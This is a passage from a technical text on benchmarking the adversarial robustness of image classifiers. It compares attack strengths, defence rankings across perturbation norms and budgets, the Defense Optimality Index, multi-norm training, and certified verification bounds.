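*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2020) compared defences under many kinds of attack, using the same attack settings for every model. The table shows six of its eight CIFAR-10 models under six of its eleven ℓ∞ attacks, at ε = 8/255. The basic iterative method (BIM) is PGD without the random start. NES and NAttack are gradient-free attacks that use the classifier's scores, with up to 20,000 queries. The convex method is a form of certified training meant for a smaller ε. RSE adds random noise inside the network, and ADP combines several networks trained to differ from one another.

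| Attack | TRADES | PGD adversarial training | Convex | RSE | ADP | Undefended | τ with BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 56.8% | 48.3% | 34.3% | 23.5% | 12.2% | 0.0% | |
| FGSM | 60.9% | 56.0% | 36.6% | 29.0% | 56.0% | 21.6% | 0.67 |
| DeepFool | 60.6% | 56.5% | 32.9% | 35.9% | 28.7% | 0.0% | 0.87 |
| BIM, by transfer | 72.2% | 70.2% | 56.7% | 60.0% | 71.4% | 70.3% | 0.07 |
| NES | 66.7% | 65.5% | 44.0% | 79.7% | 12.1% | 0.0% | 0.60 |
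| NAttack | 55.8% | 48.6% | 33.1% | 48.6% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.80 |

TRADES ranks ahead of PGD adversarial training, a closely related defence, under all eleven attacks. Croce and Hein's results showed the same kind of agreement for the first five models. The rankings of the unusual defences change much more. ADP ties for second under FGSM but drops to fifth under BIM. RSE comes first under NES, and Dong and colleagues think this is because its random outputs spoil NES's estimate of the gradient. BIM, which they adapted to the randomness, left RSE with only 23.5% accuracy.

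The transfer attack barely separates an undefended network from an adversarially trained one. Dong and colleagues generated the attack images on the TRADES model, except when TRADES was the target, when they used the model trained with PGD adversarial training. The seven other models rank in the order of their clean accuracy. The result is close to worthless for ranking the models by robustness, although each figure is a valid upper bound on that model's robustness.

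No single attack gave the lowest accuracy for every model. NAttack gave the lowest for TRADES and ADP, DeepFool for the convex method, and BIM for PGD adversarial training and RSE. A fair ranking uses the lowest valid figure for each model, or preferably the combined result for each image, even though the figures then come from different attacks. Ranking all models by the same attack favours whichever model that attack is least effective against.

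Dong and colleagues found that the order of two defences could also change with the number of attack iterations or with the perturbation budget, and they recommend plotting accuracy against both. True robust accuracy at a fixed budget does not depend on the number of iterations, so if two models swap places between 20 and 100 iterations, the shorter attack had not converged on at least one of them, and the evaluator should use the 100-iteration figures. A swap at a larger budget may reflect a real difference between the models.

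### Thousands of architectures

Comparisons of published defences involve a few dozen models at most. In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) tested 6,466 small networks, one for every distinct design in a standard collection for automated architecture search. The networks had ordinary training with no defence, and were attacked with FGSM, PGD, cross-entropy APGD and Square Attack at budgets from 0.1/255 to 8/255. Rankings of the networks under one attack at different budgets agreed more closely than rankings under different attacks.

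Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, trained the same designs adversarially and compared the two collections. They used Spearman's correlation, the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to the models' ranks. These are their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255.

| Rankings compared | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM and PGD | 0.487 | 0.998 |
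| Clean accuracy and PGD | 0.322 | 0.985 |
| Clean accuracy and FGSM | 0.891 | 0.989 |

With ordinary training, the FGSM ranking is much closer to the ranking by clean accuracy than to the PGD ranking. The low correlations with PGD may partly be noise, because undefended networks usually lose almost all their accuracy at this budget, leaving only small differences to rank. Jung and colleagues also found that rankings under the multi-step attacks hardly carried over from one image dataset to another, with correlations near zero or negative.

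With adversarial training, FGSM and PGD rank models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.998. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because ranking by clean accuracy, with no attack, already gives a correlation of 0.985 with the PGD ranking. Some designs learn the task much better than others, and nearly any measurement will rank them higher. Wu and colleagues note that the clean and robust rankings match well among the poorer designs but differ more among the best ones. A correlation over thousands of models can therefore be high even when the order of the best few is uncertain, so it helps to recompute it for the top ten.

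Both groups also ran programs that searched for a robust design using one measurement. The table shows the PGD accuracy of the designs that a local search found, averaged over 100 runs. Jung and colleagues searched and tested at 1/255, and Wu and colleagues at 8/255.

| Design | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Best in the collection | 58.85% | 48.2% |
| Found by searching on FGSM accuracy | 48.27% | 48.1% |
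| Found by searching on clean accuracy | 41.17% | 47.8% |

Choosing by FGSM lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point among the adversarially trained networks. It lowered accuracy by more than 10 points among the ordinary ones, even though the search had come within 0.14 points of the best FGSM accuracy in the collection. The gap was larger still under APGD, where the designs found by FGSM reached 23.18%, compared with 54.02% for the best design. The 54.02% may be an overestimate because it comes from a single attack with the cross-entropy loss.

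These studies help researchers decide when a short attack that takes little compute is good enough for ranking defences. Such an attack can pick out the better half of the candidates if they all have the same training method and differ only in size or layout, but its ranking may be badly wrong if they include a new training method or an unusual layer.

### Newer models at the standard budget

Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack and their own ensembles on 1,000 images for each of 30 defended models, most of them newer than those in Croce and Hein's test. On CIFAR-10 at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, AutoAttack separates 185 of the 190 pairs of models, and the 12,000-pass and 4,000-pass ensembles both give the same order as AutoAttack for the same 184 of them. On ImageNet at 4/255, all 45 pairs keep their order.

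Only two models swap places, one by Addepalli and colleagues and one by Engstrom and colleagues. AutoAttack left them with 51.1% and 51.0% accuracy respectively, while the 12,000-pass ensemble left them with 51.2% and 51.5%. Every figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the evaluator should keep the lower one for each model. This restores AutoAttack's order with a gap of one image, which is too small for any test to separate the two models.

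The leaders are also close. Two models tie at 67.8% under AutoAttack, and the next has 66.5%. That lead of 13 images is significant only if the two models being compared differ on no more than about 40 of the 1,000 images. A shared first place for at least the top two would describe the evidence better than a leaderboard that ranks the three models first, second and third.

Three pairs of CIFAR-10 models change order under the 12,000-pass ensemble when the attacks use the ℓ2 norm with a budget of 0.5. In each pair, the model that moves up was trained against ℓ2 changes, and the one that moves down was trained only against ℓ∞ changes. Relative to the new ensemble, AutoAttack overstated the robustness of the ℓ∞-trained models by up to 1.5 points but did not overstate that of the ℓ2-trained models. Because the overestimates were similar within each group but differed between groups, the order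 changed only in pairs with one model from each group.

The tests behind the near-perfect match in ℓ∞ are not independent. Versions of Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy and DLR losses take up 80% of the passes in the 4,000-pass ensemble and 62.5% in the 12,000-pass one, and AutoAttack also uses Auto-PGD with both losses. The match is good evidence that neither ensemble ran out of passes. But if Auto-PGD misses many adversarial examples on one of these models, both ensembles could miss them too. Checking for this would take a long gradient-free run or an attack designed for that model.

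## Repeating the comparison at other perturbation sizes and norms

Even when all the attacks are strong, the ranking of defences often changes when the evaluator uses larger or smaller perturbations or measures them in a different norm.

### Why robustness curves cross

A robustness curve starts at the model's clean accuracy, and how steeply it falls depends on how far the images lie from the decision boundary. Training against larger perturbations usually moves the boundary away from many images but lowers clean accuracy. The resulting curve starts below that of a model with higher clean accuracy but may cross above it at some larger ε.

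In Dong and colleagues' benchmark, the median ℓ∞ perturbation that the basic iterative method needed to cause an error was 0.018 for the noise-based defence RSE and 0.016 for the convex method, which is intended for perturbations up to 2/255. At the median, a defence's accuracy has fallen to about 50%.

| Budget | RSE | Convex |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.1% | 66.3% |
| 0.016, or about 4/255 | At least 50% | About 50% |
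| 8/255 | 23.5% | 34.3% |

RSE ranks first at a perturbation size of 4/255 but second at 8/255, so the measured curves cross somewhere between the two. Testing at only one of these sizes would miss the change in ranking.

Measured curves can also cross when the true ones don't, because an attack may overstate one defence's robustness more at some budgets than at others. Croce and colleagues note that a few of Dong and colleagues' robust accuracy figures were higher than those in the defences' own papers, so some of the attacks were too weak. An evaluator who finds a crossing should repeat the test with a stronger attack at budgets on both sides of it. The exact crossing point is always uncertain, because the two accuracies are nearly equal there and a few images can shift it.

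### How far the ranks move

Scionis and colleagues recomputed AutoAttack's ranking of their 30 defences at ten perturbation sizes. Under the ℓ2 norm on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places. Under the ℓ∞ norm on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two.

These counts depend on the range of budgets tested. Adding a budget can raise them but never lower them. At budgets close to zero, the ranking is almost the same as the ranking by clean accuracy. At very large budgets, nearly all models misclassify nearly every image, so the ranking depends on only a few images.

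A model can move several places in the ranking because of a small change in accuracy. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, five of the CIFAR-10 models have accuracies between 64.2% and 65.8% under AutoAttack, so the lowest could pass the other four by gaining less than two percentage points on them. An evaluator should therefore choose the budgets before running the attacks and report the gaps in accuracy along with the ranks.

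Scionis and colleagues show one pair of ImageNet models whose ℓ∞ curves cross beyond the standard budget of 4/255. At 4/255, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' model leads Chen and Lee's by 53.9% to 45.2%, but it falls behind at larger budgets. Scionis and colleagues describe this as the only such case they observed in ℓ∞. If so, most of the changes in the ImageNet ranking occurred below 4/255.

### One score for the whole curve

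To rank defences without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index (DOI). They run the same attack ensemble on every defence $f$ in a set $\mathcal{M}$, which gives a distance $d(x_i; f)$ for each image. For each image, they then take the largest distance that any of the defences achieves:

$$d^\star(x_i) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{M}} d(x_i; f).$$

These distances belong to an imaginary model that is as robust on every image as the best defence in the set. Its curve, $\rho^\star$, is called the defence frontier, and it reaches zero at some budget $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{def}}$. A defence's score is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier:

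$$\mathrm{DOI}(f) = \frac{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{def}}} \rho(\varepsilon; f)\, d\varepsilon}{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{def}}} \rho^\star(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon} = \frac{\sum_i d(x_i; f)}{\sum_i d^\star(x_i)}.$$

The second form follows because the area under a robustness curve is the mean distance, and no distance in the set exceeds $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{def}}$. The DOI is therefore a mean distance on a scale from 0 to 1, so ranking by DOI is the same as ranking by mean distance.

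Suppose defence A has distances of 2, 6 and 10 levels on three images, and defence B has 4, 5 and 4. The frontier distances are 4, 6 and 10, so A scores 18/20, or 90%, and B scores 13/20, or 65%. Like any mean distance, the score can rank defences differently from accuracy at a single budget. At a budget of 3 levels, B resists on all three images and A on only two.

The ranking of real models also changes with perturbation size. In ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues' model has the highest DOI (87.7%), followed by Cui and colleagues' (83.8%) and Zekai Wang and colleagues' (83.7%). At 8/255, however, Gowal's model comes third, with 66.7% accuracy against 67.9% and 67.8% for the other two. The reversal is much larger in ℓ2. A model by Maini and colleagues has a slightly higher DOI than Zekai Wang's (60.4% against 59.5%), but its accuracy at the standard budget is much lower (58.9% against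 70.3%). Their accuracy curves cross beyond that budget, and the lead Maini's model has at larger sizes raises its DOI.

The most robust image in the whole comparison sets $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{def}}$, which affects how much the larger perturbation sizes count. A perturbation of size $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{def}}$ may alter what the picture shows. It would be safer to stop both integrals at the largest size that leaves the content recognisable, though someone would have to choose that size.

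The score also depends on which other defences are in the set. Adding a defence C with distances of 12, 1 and 1 to A and B raises the frontier total from 20 to 28, which lowers A's score from 90% to 64% and B's from 65% to 46%. Their order stays the same because both scores are divided by the same total.

Scores in different norms are not comparable. Maini's model scores nearly the same in ℓ1 (60.0%) and ℓ2 (60.4%), but ranks third in ℓ1 and seventh in ℓ2.

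Weak attacks distort every score in the table. If one defence masks its gradients, its measured distances are too large, which raises the frontier and lowers the other defences' scores. In the ℓ0 results, the score of Maini's model rose from 60.8% after 4,000 passes per image to 64.6% after 12,000. More passes can only shorten the model's distances, so its score rose only because the frontier fell proportionally further.

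### The same model in another norm

The table shows the accuracies of five CIFAR-10 models at the standard perturbation size in each of three norms. Scionis and colleagues measured them on 1,000 images using 12,000-pass attack ensembles.

| Model | Norm used in training | ℓ1, ε = 12 | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli | ℓ∞ | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
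| Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli | ℓ2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues | ℓ1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| Maini and colleagues | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |

Gowal's model loses almost all of its robustness under ℓ1 attacks. An ℓ1 budget of 12 lets an attacker change 12 of the image's 3,072 values from 0 to 255, while ℓ∞ training at 8/255 only exposes the model to shifts of at most 8 levels per value. The ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is closer to what the model saw in training. Spread evenly over the image, it shifts each value by about 2.3 levels, well within the ℓ∞ limit, which probably explains why so much of the robustness carries over to ℓ2.

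Maini's model scores 31 points lower than Gowal's in ℓ∞ and 32 points higher in ℓ1. The table can't isolate how much of this difference comes from training in several norms, because the training recipes also differ in other ways. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's ℓ2 model, trained in only one norm, beats Maini's in all three columns. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's two models are easier to compare because both are ResNet-18 networks. The one trained in ℓ2 scores 13 points lower than the other in ℓ∞ but 39 points higher in ℓ1.

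Even a model's training norm and its accuracy in that norm don't predict its accuracy in other norms. On ImageNet, Chen and Lee's model and one by Debenedetti and colleagues both had ℓ∞ training, and their ℓ∞ accuracies at ε = 4/255 are 45.3% and 46.1%, respectively. Their accuracies are 8.1% and 36.1% in ℓ1 at ε = 40, and 4.8% and 25.6% in ℓ2 at ε = 3.

If the attacker may choose the norm for each image, the threat model is the union of the three allowed sets. A model's accuracy against the union is at most its lowest accuracy against any one of the sets. As with any group of attacks, the evaluator has to compute it image by image, counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.

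### Training against several norms

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that robustness in one norm can rule out robustness in another. Their proof uses an artificial two-class problem in which the label $y$ is +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals $y$, and each of $d$ weak features is normally distributed with mean $y\eta$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

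With $d$ = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the weak features for class +1 add up to 300 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, so the sign of their sum gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η = 0.06 can lower every weak feature by that amount, which takes the average sum to −300, but can change the strong feature by only 0.06. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can change the sum of the weak features by only 2.

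A classifier therefore has to use the strong feature to resist the ℓ∞ attack and the weak features to resist the ℓ1 attack. Tramèr and Boneh proved that any classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. The theorem applies to this artificial data, so it doesn't show how large the conflict is for photographs.

Training CIFAR-10 networks against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 and ℓ1 changes of 2000/255 (about 7.8) shows how much robustness to one attack conflicts with robustness to the other. The "avg" method trains on the adversarial examples from both attacks, and the "max" method trains only on whichever example has the higher loss. Networks trained on a single attack reached 71.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ and 66.2% against ℓ1. With no conflict, one network could have reached 66.2% against the union, which counts an image as correct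 only if the network classifies it correctly under both attacks. The max method reached 61.1% and the avg method 59.4%.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) narrowed the gap in robustness between norms by combining the norms inside the attack used for training. At every step, its multi steepest descent (MSD) method tries one step in each norm, projects each result back into that norm's allowed set and keeps the one with the highest loss. The attack can therefore switch norms between steps, while the max method runs a separate attack in each norm from start to finish. The table gives the paper's CIFAR-10 results on 1,000 images.

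| Training | Clean | ℓ∞, ε = 0.03 | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | ℓ1, ε = 12 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| ℓ1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Avg | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

MSD scored 2.7 points lower in ℓ∞ than a model trained in that norm alone, but 37 points higher in ℓ1. Avg scored slightly higher than MSD in ℓ1 and ℓ2 but 6.4 points lower against the union, because an attacker who can choose the norm will often choose ℓ∞. Of the two simpler methods, avg did better on CIFAR-10 and max did better on MNIST, by 42.1% to 34.9%. MSD reached 58.4% on MNIST.

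### A false claim and a claim that does not extend

The ℓ∞-only and ℓ1-only networks in Maini and colleagues' table both have low accuracy under ℓ1 attacks, but for different reasons. The ℓ∞-only network kept 50.7% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 16.0% under ℓ1 attacks. The ℓ1 result shows that a claim of about 50% robustness in ℓ∞ does not extend to ℓ1, but it does not contradict that claim, which never covered changes to a few pixels.

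The ℓ1-only network resisted ℓ1 PGD reasonably well, so its developers could have claimed ℓ1 robustness. Attacks that use only the predicted label would have refuted that claim, because they cut its ℓ1 accuracy to 7.9% while staying within the norm and budget used in training. Better training in other norms might help the ℓ∞-only network, but PGD overestimated the ℓ1-only network's robustness even in the norm it was trained on.

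To tell the two cases apart, the evaluator can measure the perturbation in every successful adversarial image using the norm from the robustness claim, whichever attack produced the image. This takes almost no computation and can lower the measured accuracy in that norm.

Maini and colleagues reported accuracies of 53.0% in ℓ1 and 47.0% against the union, but a later test puts the union figure in doubt. Scionis and colleagues measured 40.3% in ℓ1, at the same budget of 12, on a network they attribute to the same paper. Accuracy against the union can't exceed accuracy in ℓ1, so if the networks are the same, 47.0% was too high. Scionis and colleagues don't say which of the paper's networks they tested, and the test images may differ, though sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a drop of nearly 13 points.

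ℓ1 results from that period need particular care. The standard PGD step for ℓ1 changes only the value with the largest gradient, so the attack moves very slowly. Tramèr and Boneh wrote a faster version that changes a chosen share of the values at each step. With a share of 1%, it would change about 31 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 values.

A network can also mask its gradients in one norm and not in another. Tramèr and Boneh found that their ℓ∞-trained MNIST network had learned filters that ignore any pixel value below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can't raise them above that threshold. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can, but the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so it doesn't direct PGD to make that change. The network looked robust under PGD in those norms until gradient-free attacks broke it. An evaluator who moves to a new norm should therefore run a gradient-free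 attack in that norm, even if such an attack didn't lower accuracy any further in the training norm.

### Changes that no norm describes well

Warping an image slightly or adding fog can change many pixel values a lot without hiding what the image shows. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested 48 adversarially trained models against eight attacks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They used ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, an elastic attack that warps the image, and four new attacks that respectively optimise simulated fog, simulated snow, a striped noise pattern called Gabor noise, and changes made inside the JPEG compression format.

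The sizes of these changes have no common unit, so Kang and colleagues compare each model with models trained on the attack in question. For an attack $A$ at six sizes $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_6$, a model's score is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)},$$

where Acc is the model's accuracy and ATA is the best accuracy that adversarial training against $A$ achieved at that size. A score of 50 means half the accuracy of specially trained models, not 50% accuracy. The table shows what happened as Kang and colleagues raised the ℓ∞ budget used in training. The last column averages the scores for every attack except ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

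| Training budget in ℓ∞ | Clean accuracy | Score in ℓ∞ | Mean score, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some ℓ∞ training helped against all kinds of change, but increasing the training perturbation size from 8 to 16 raised the ℓ∞ score by 6.5 and lowered the mean score for the other attacks by 4.7. A developer who checked only the ℓ∞ score would have missed that drop. Training in ℓ2 did better on the other attacks, with a mean of up to 50.7. Kang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier chose one specific wrong label, so the accuracies behind these scores are higher than they would be if any error counted.

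In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) ran a wider test on CIFAR-10, with 16 defended models and nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The attacks included colour shifts, small movements of pixels and changes limited by a learned measure of visual similarity. For each of the 180 combinations of attack type and strength, they calculated a "competitiveness ratio" by dividing the model's accuracy by that of a ResNet-18 trained on the same attack and multiplying by 100.

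The best average ratio was 67.76, for a model by Madaan and colleagues trained with three norms and extra data. An ℓ2-trained model by Rebuffi and colleagues was next, with 65.44. The best worst-case ratio was only 3.30. Since the ResNet-18's accuracy can't exceed 100%, even that model had at most 3.3% accuracy under its worst attack, below the 10% expected from random guessing. The ResNet-18 trained on that attack was about 30 times as accurate, so it was possible to resist the attack.

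The three models that did best in the worst case ranked only fourth to sixth on average, and they had the lowest clean accuracies of all 16. Attacks that move pixels around were generally the hardest to resist. The highest average against the elastic attack was 38.48, from a model with ℓ∞ training that ranked seventh overall.

A classifier that resists several kinds of change separately may be less robust when an attacker combines them. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ∞ changes and against small rotations and shifts, and it kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker could use either kind on each image. When the attacker could split the budget to apply smaller amounts of both, accuracy fell to 56.0%. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Anyone claiming robustness to several kinds of change therefore has to state whether the attacker may combine them.

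## Comparing attack results with proven bounds

Verification can give a lower bound on true robust accuracy, which attacks can't. It does this by proving, for individual images, that no allowed change can make the classifier mislabel the image. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images with such a proof. An image without one may still be robust, because the verification method may be too crude to prove it or may have run out of time.

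Suppose a model misclassifies 200 of 1,000 test images without any attack, and attacks cause errors on another 350. Only the remaining 450 need verification. If the verifier certifies 390 of them and runs out of time on the other 60, true robust accuracy is between 39% and 45%. Both bounds must come from the same network, images and perturbation budget. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports certified and AutoAttack accuracy for the same networks, which gives both bounds. If an attack breaks an image that the verifier certified, either one of the programs has a bug or the two tested different threat models.

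### Interval bounds and exact methods

Interval bounds are the fastest method. They start from the range each pixel value can take and compute a range for every neuron, one layer at a time. If a layer computes $Wx + b$ and its inputs lie between $l$ and $u$, its outputs are at least

$$W^{+} l + W^{-} u + b,$$

where $W^{+}$ contains only the positive weights and $W^{-}$ only the negative ones. Swapping $l$ and $u$ gives the upper limit. The image is certified if the correct class's lead over every other class stays positive throughout its final range.

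These ranges are often far too wide because the method treats neurons as independent. Most networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. For example, suppose an input $x$ between −1 and 1 feeds two neurons, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and the correct class has a lead of $1.2 - h_1 - h_2$. Each neuron can reach 1, so interval bounds guarantee only that the lead is at least −0.8, which doesn't prove that the correct class always wins. But only one of the neurons can be positive at a time, so their sum never exceeds 1 and the lead never falls below 0.2.

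Branch and bound solves this by splitting the problem into cases. If $x$ is zero or more, $h_2$ is zero and interval bounds give a lead of at least 0.2. If $x$ is negative, $h_1$ is zero and the bound is the same. Both cases are safe, so the image is certified. In a real network, $k$ uncertain neurons can produce up to $2^k$ cases, though good bounds settle many of them early.

Mixed-integer programming gives the same choices to a general-purpose solver. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe a ReLU with input $x$ between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$ and output $h$ by the constraints

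$$h \ge 0, \quad h \ge x, \quad h \le u a, \quad h \le x - l(1 - a), \quad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Setting $a = 1$ forces $h = x$, and setting $a = 0$ forces $h = 0$. The solver looks for an allowed image on which a wrong class has the highest logit. It either finds one, which is an adversarial example, or proves that none exists.

Mixed-integer programming and branch and bound are complete methods. Given enough time, they can determine whether the network is robust on any image within the budget. The time this takes depends heavily on how the network was trained, because training affects how many neurons can switch between zero and positive within the budget, and only those neurons need a choice of $a$. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same 4,804 ReLUs at ε = 0.1. The network trained for certification had 121 such neurons per image on average, and verification took 3.5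 seconds per image. The adversarially trained network had 546, and verification took 136 seconds.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can handle much larger networks, but it certifies a different classifier. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the image, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the original network on them and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least $p > 1/2$ under the noise, no ℓ2 change smaller than

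$$r = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

The evaluator estimates a lower limit for $p$ from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If the classifier labels all 1,000 noisy copies of an image correctly, $p$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which certifies a radius of 0.62 when σ = 0.25. If it labels all of 100,000 copies correctly, the radius is 0.95. At this confidence level, a test of 10,000 images could contain about ten false certificates on average.

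The sampling takes a lot of computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) tested noise levels from 0.12 to 1.00 on CIFAR-10. It used 100,000 samples on an NVIDIA Jetson, a small computer for running neural networks, but only 10,000 on a Raspberry Pi.

An ℓ2 guarantee is also weak when converted to ℓ∞. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, nearly twice the radius of 0.95. More noise would increase the radius but also make the copies harder to classify.

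To get an upper bound that can be compared with a smoothing certificate, the evaluator has to attack the smoothed classifier, averaging gradients over the noise as for any randomised defence. An attack on the original network gives the wrong bound, since that network may have no robustness at all.

### The interval for one MNIST model

The certified MNIST network that came first in Croce and Hein's test, published by Huan Zhang and colleagues in 2020, has a clean accuracy of 98.38% and a verified lower bound of 93.32% at ε = 0.3. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. With the lower bound, this places true robust accuracy between 93.32% and 93.96%, a range of 0.64 points, or 64 of the 10,000 test images. The table shows how much each attack overstated robust accuracy and how many correctly classified images it broke.

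| Attack | Accuracy | Overestimate in points | Images broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 93.96% | 0 to 0.64 | 442 |
| Square Attack | 93.97% | 0.01 to 0.65 | 441 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 94.88% | 0.92 to 1.56 | 350 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 95.32% | 1.36 to 2.00 | 306 |
| FAB, targeted | 96.84% | 2.88 to 3.52 | 154 |

The AutoAttack result alone gives the smaller number in each range, but the larger one requires the proof. Between 442 and 506 correctly classified images have an adversarial example. FAB found about a third of them, yet it overestimated robust accuracy by only about 3 points. When robust accuracy is high, an attack can miss most of the adversarial examples and still come within a few points of the true value.

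The lower bound also shows that the certified model is more robust than Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, which has 88.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. The certified model's lead is at least 4.82 points, far too much to be due to the choice of images, since $z$ in McNemar's test is at least 11.

### Attacks compared with exact answers

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured how far the distances found by the Carlini-Wagner attack exceed the true minimum. Their MNIST network had fewer than 100 hidden neurons. For each of ten images and each of its nine wrong classes, they ran the attack and then used Reluplex, a complete verifier, in a binary search for the smallest change that produced that class. The search stopped once it narrowed the distance to within 0.001.

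In ℓ∞, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches on the undefended network. In those cases, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038. Reluplex improved on the attack's distance by about 12% per case on average. These were probably the easier cases, since the attack's distance averaged 0.063 over all 90. On an adversarially trained version of the network, Reluplex finished 81 searches, in which the attack's distance averaged 0.211 and the true minimum averaged 0.193.

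Many individual results were much worse, with a true minimum 30% or 40% smaller than the distance the attack found. Gradient descent had first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and ended at a more distant one. When Carlini and colleagues began with a small step towards the true minimum, the attack reached it, but random steps didn't help much. Random restarts may therefore fail to correct this error even on a tiny network.

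The same searches tested adversarial training. In the 35 cases that Reluplex finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. That gain holds against every possible attack, but only for these images and target classes. In 7 of the 35 cases, adversarial training reduced the distance.

Tjeng and colleagues calculated exact robust accuracy on the full MNIST test set. For some larger networks, they could only narrow it to a small interval, because a few images reached the 20-minute time limit. The table converts their error rates to accuracies. The last column gives the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed, counting only images that the network classifies correctly before any attack. The four small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but each was trained for its own ε.

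| Network and budget | ReLUs | PGD | True accuracy | Vulnerable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 0.1 | 400 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 12% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, 0.1 | 4,804 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 11% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, 0.2 | 4,804 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 18% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, 0.3 | 4,804 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 21% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, 0.4 | 4,804 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 43% |
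| MNIST, large convolutional, 0.3 | 48,064 | 80.30% | 75.81% to 75.88% | 34% |
| CIFAR-10, residual, 8/255 | 107,496 | 23.48% | 22.40% to 22.71% | 18% to 23% |

PGD overstated robust accuracy by 0.27 percentage points on one network and by 9.76 on another of the same size. On the CIFAR-10 network it overstated it by no more than about a point, but that network classifies only 27% of unmodified images correctly, which left few images to attack. A modern ensemble of attacks would probably have missed fewer adversarial examples than this PGD attack did.

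PGD mostly missed images whose nearest adversarial example was just within the budget ε. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible at distances just below ε, which would make it look robust under PGD when it isn't.

Fast lower bounds can be even further from the true accuracy than attack results. For the MNIST network at ε = 0.4, the best earlier certification method guaranteed only 37.51% accuracy, which was 13.5 points too low. The interval between the bounds can be wide even for a small network. For another MNIST network with 500 ReLUs, the solver ran out of time on 16% of images at ε = 0.1, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from 69.19% to 85.64%.

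### Certified and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10

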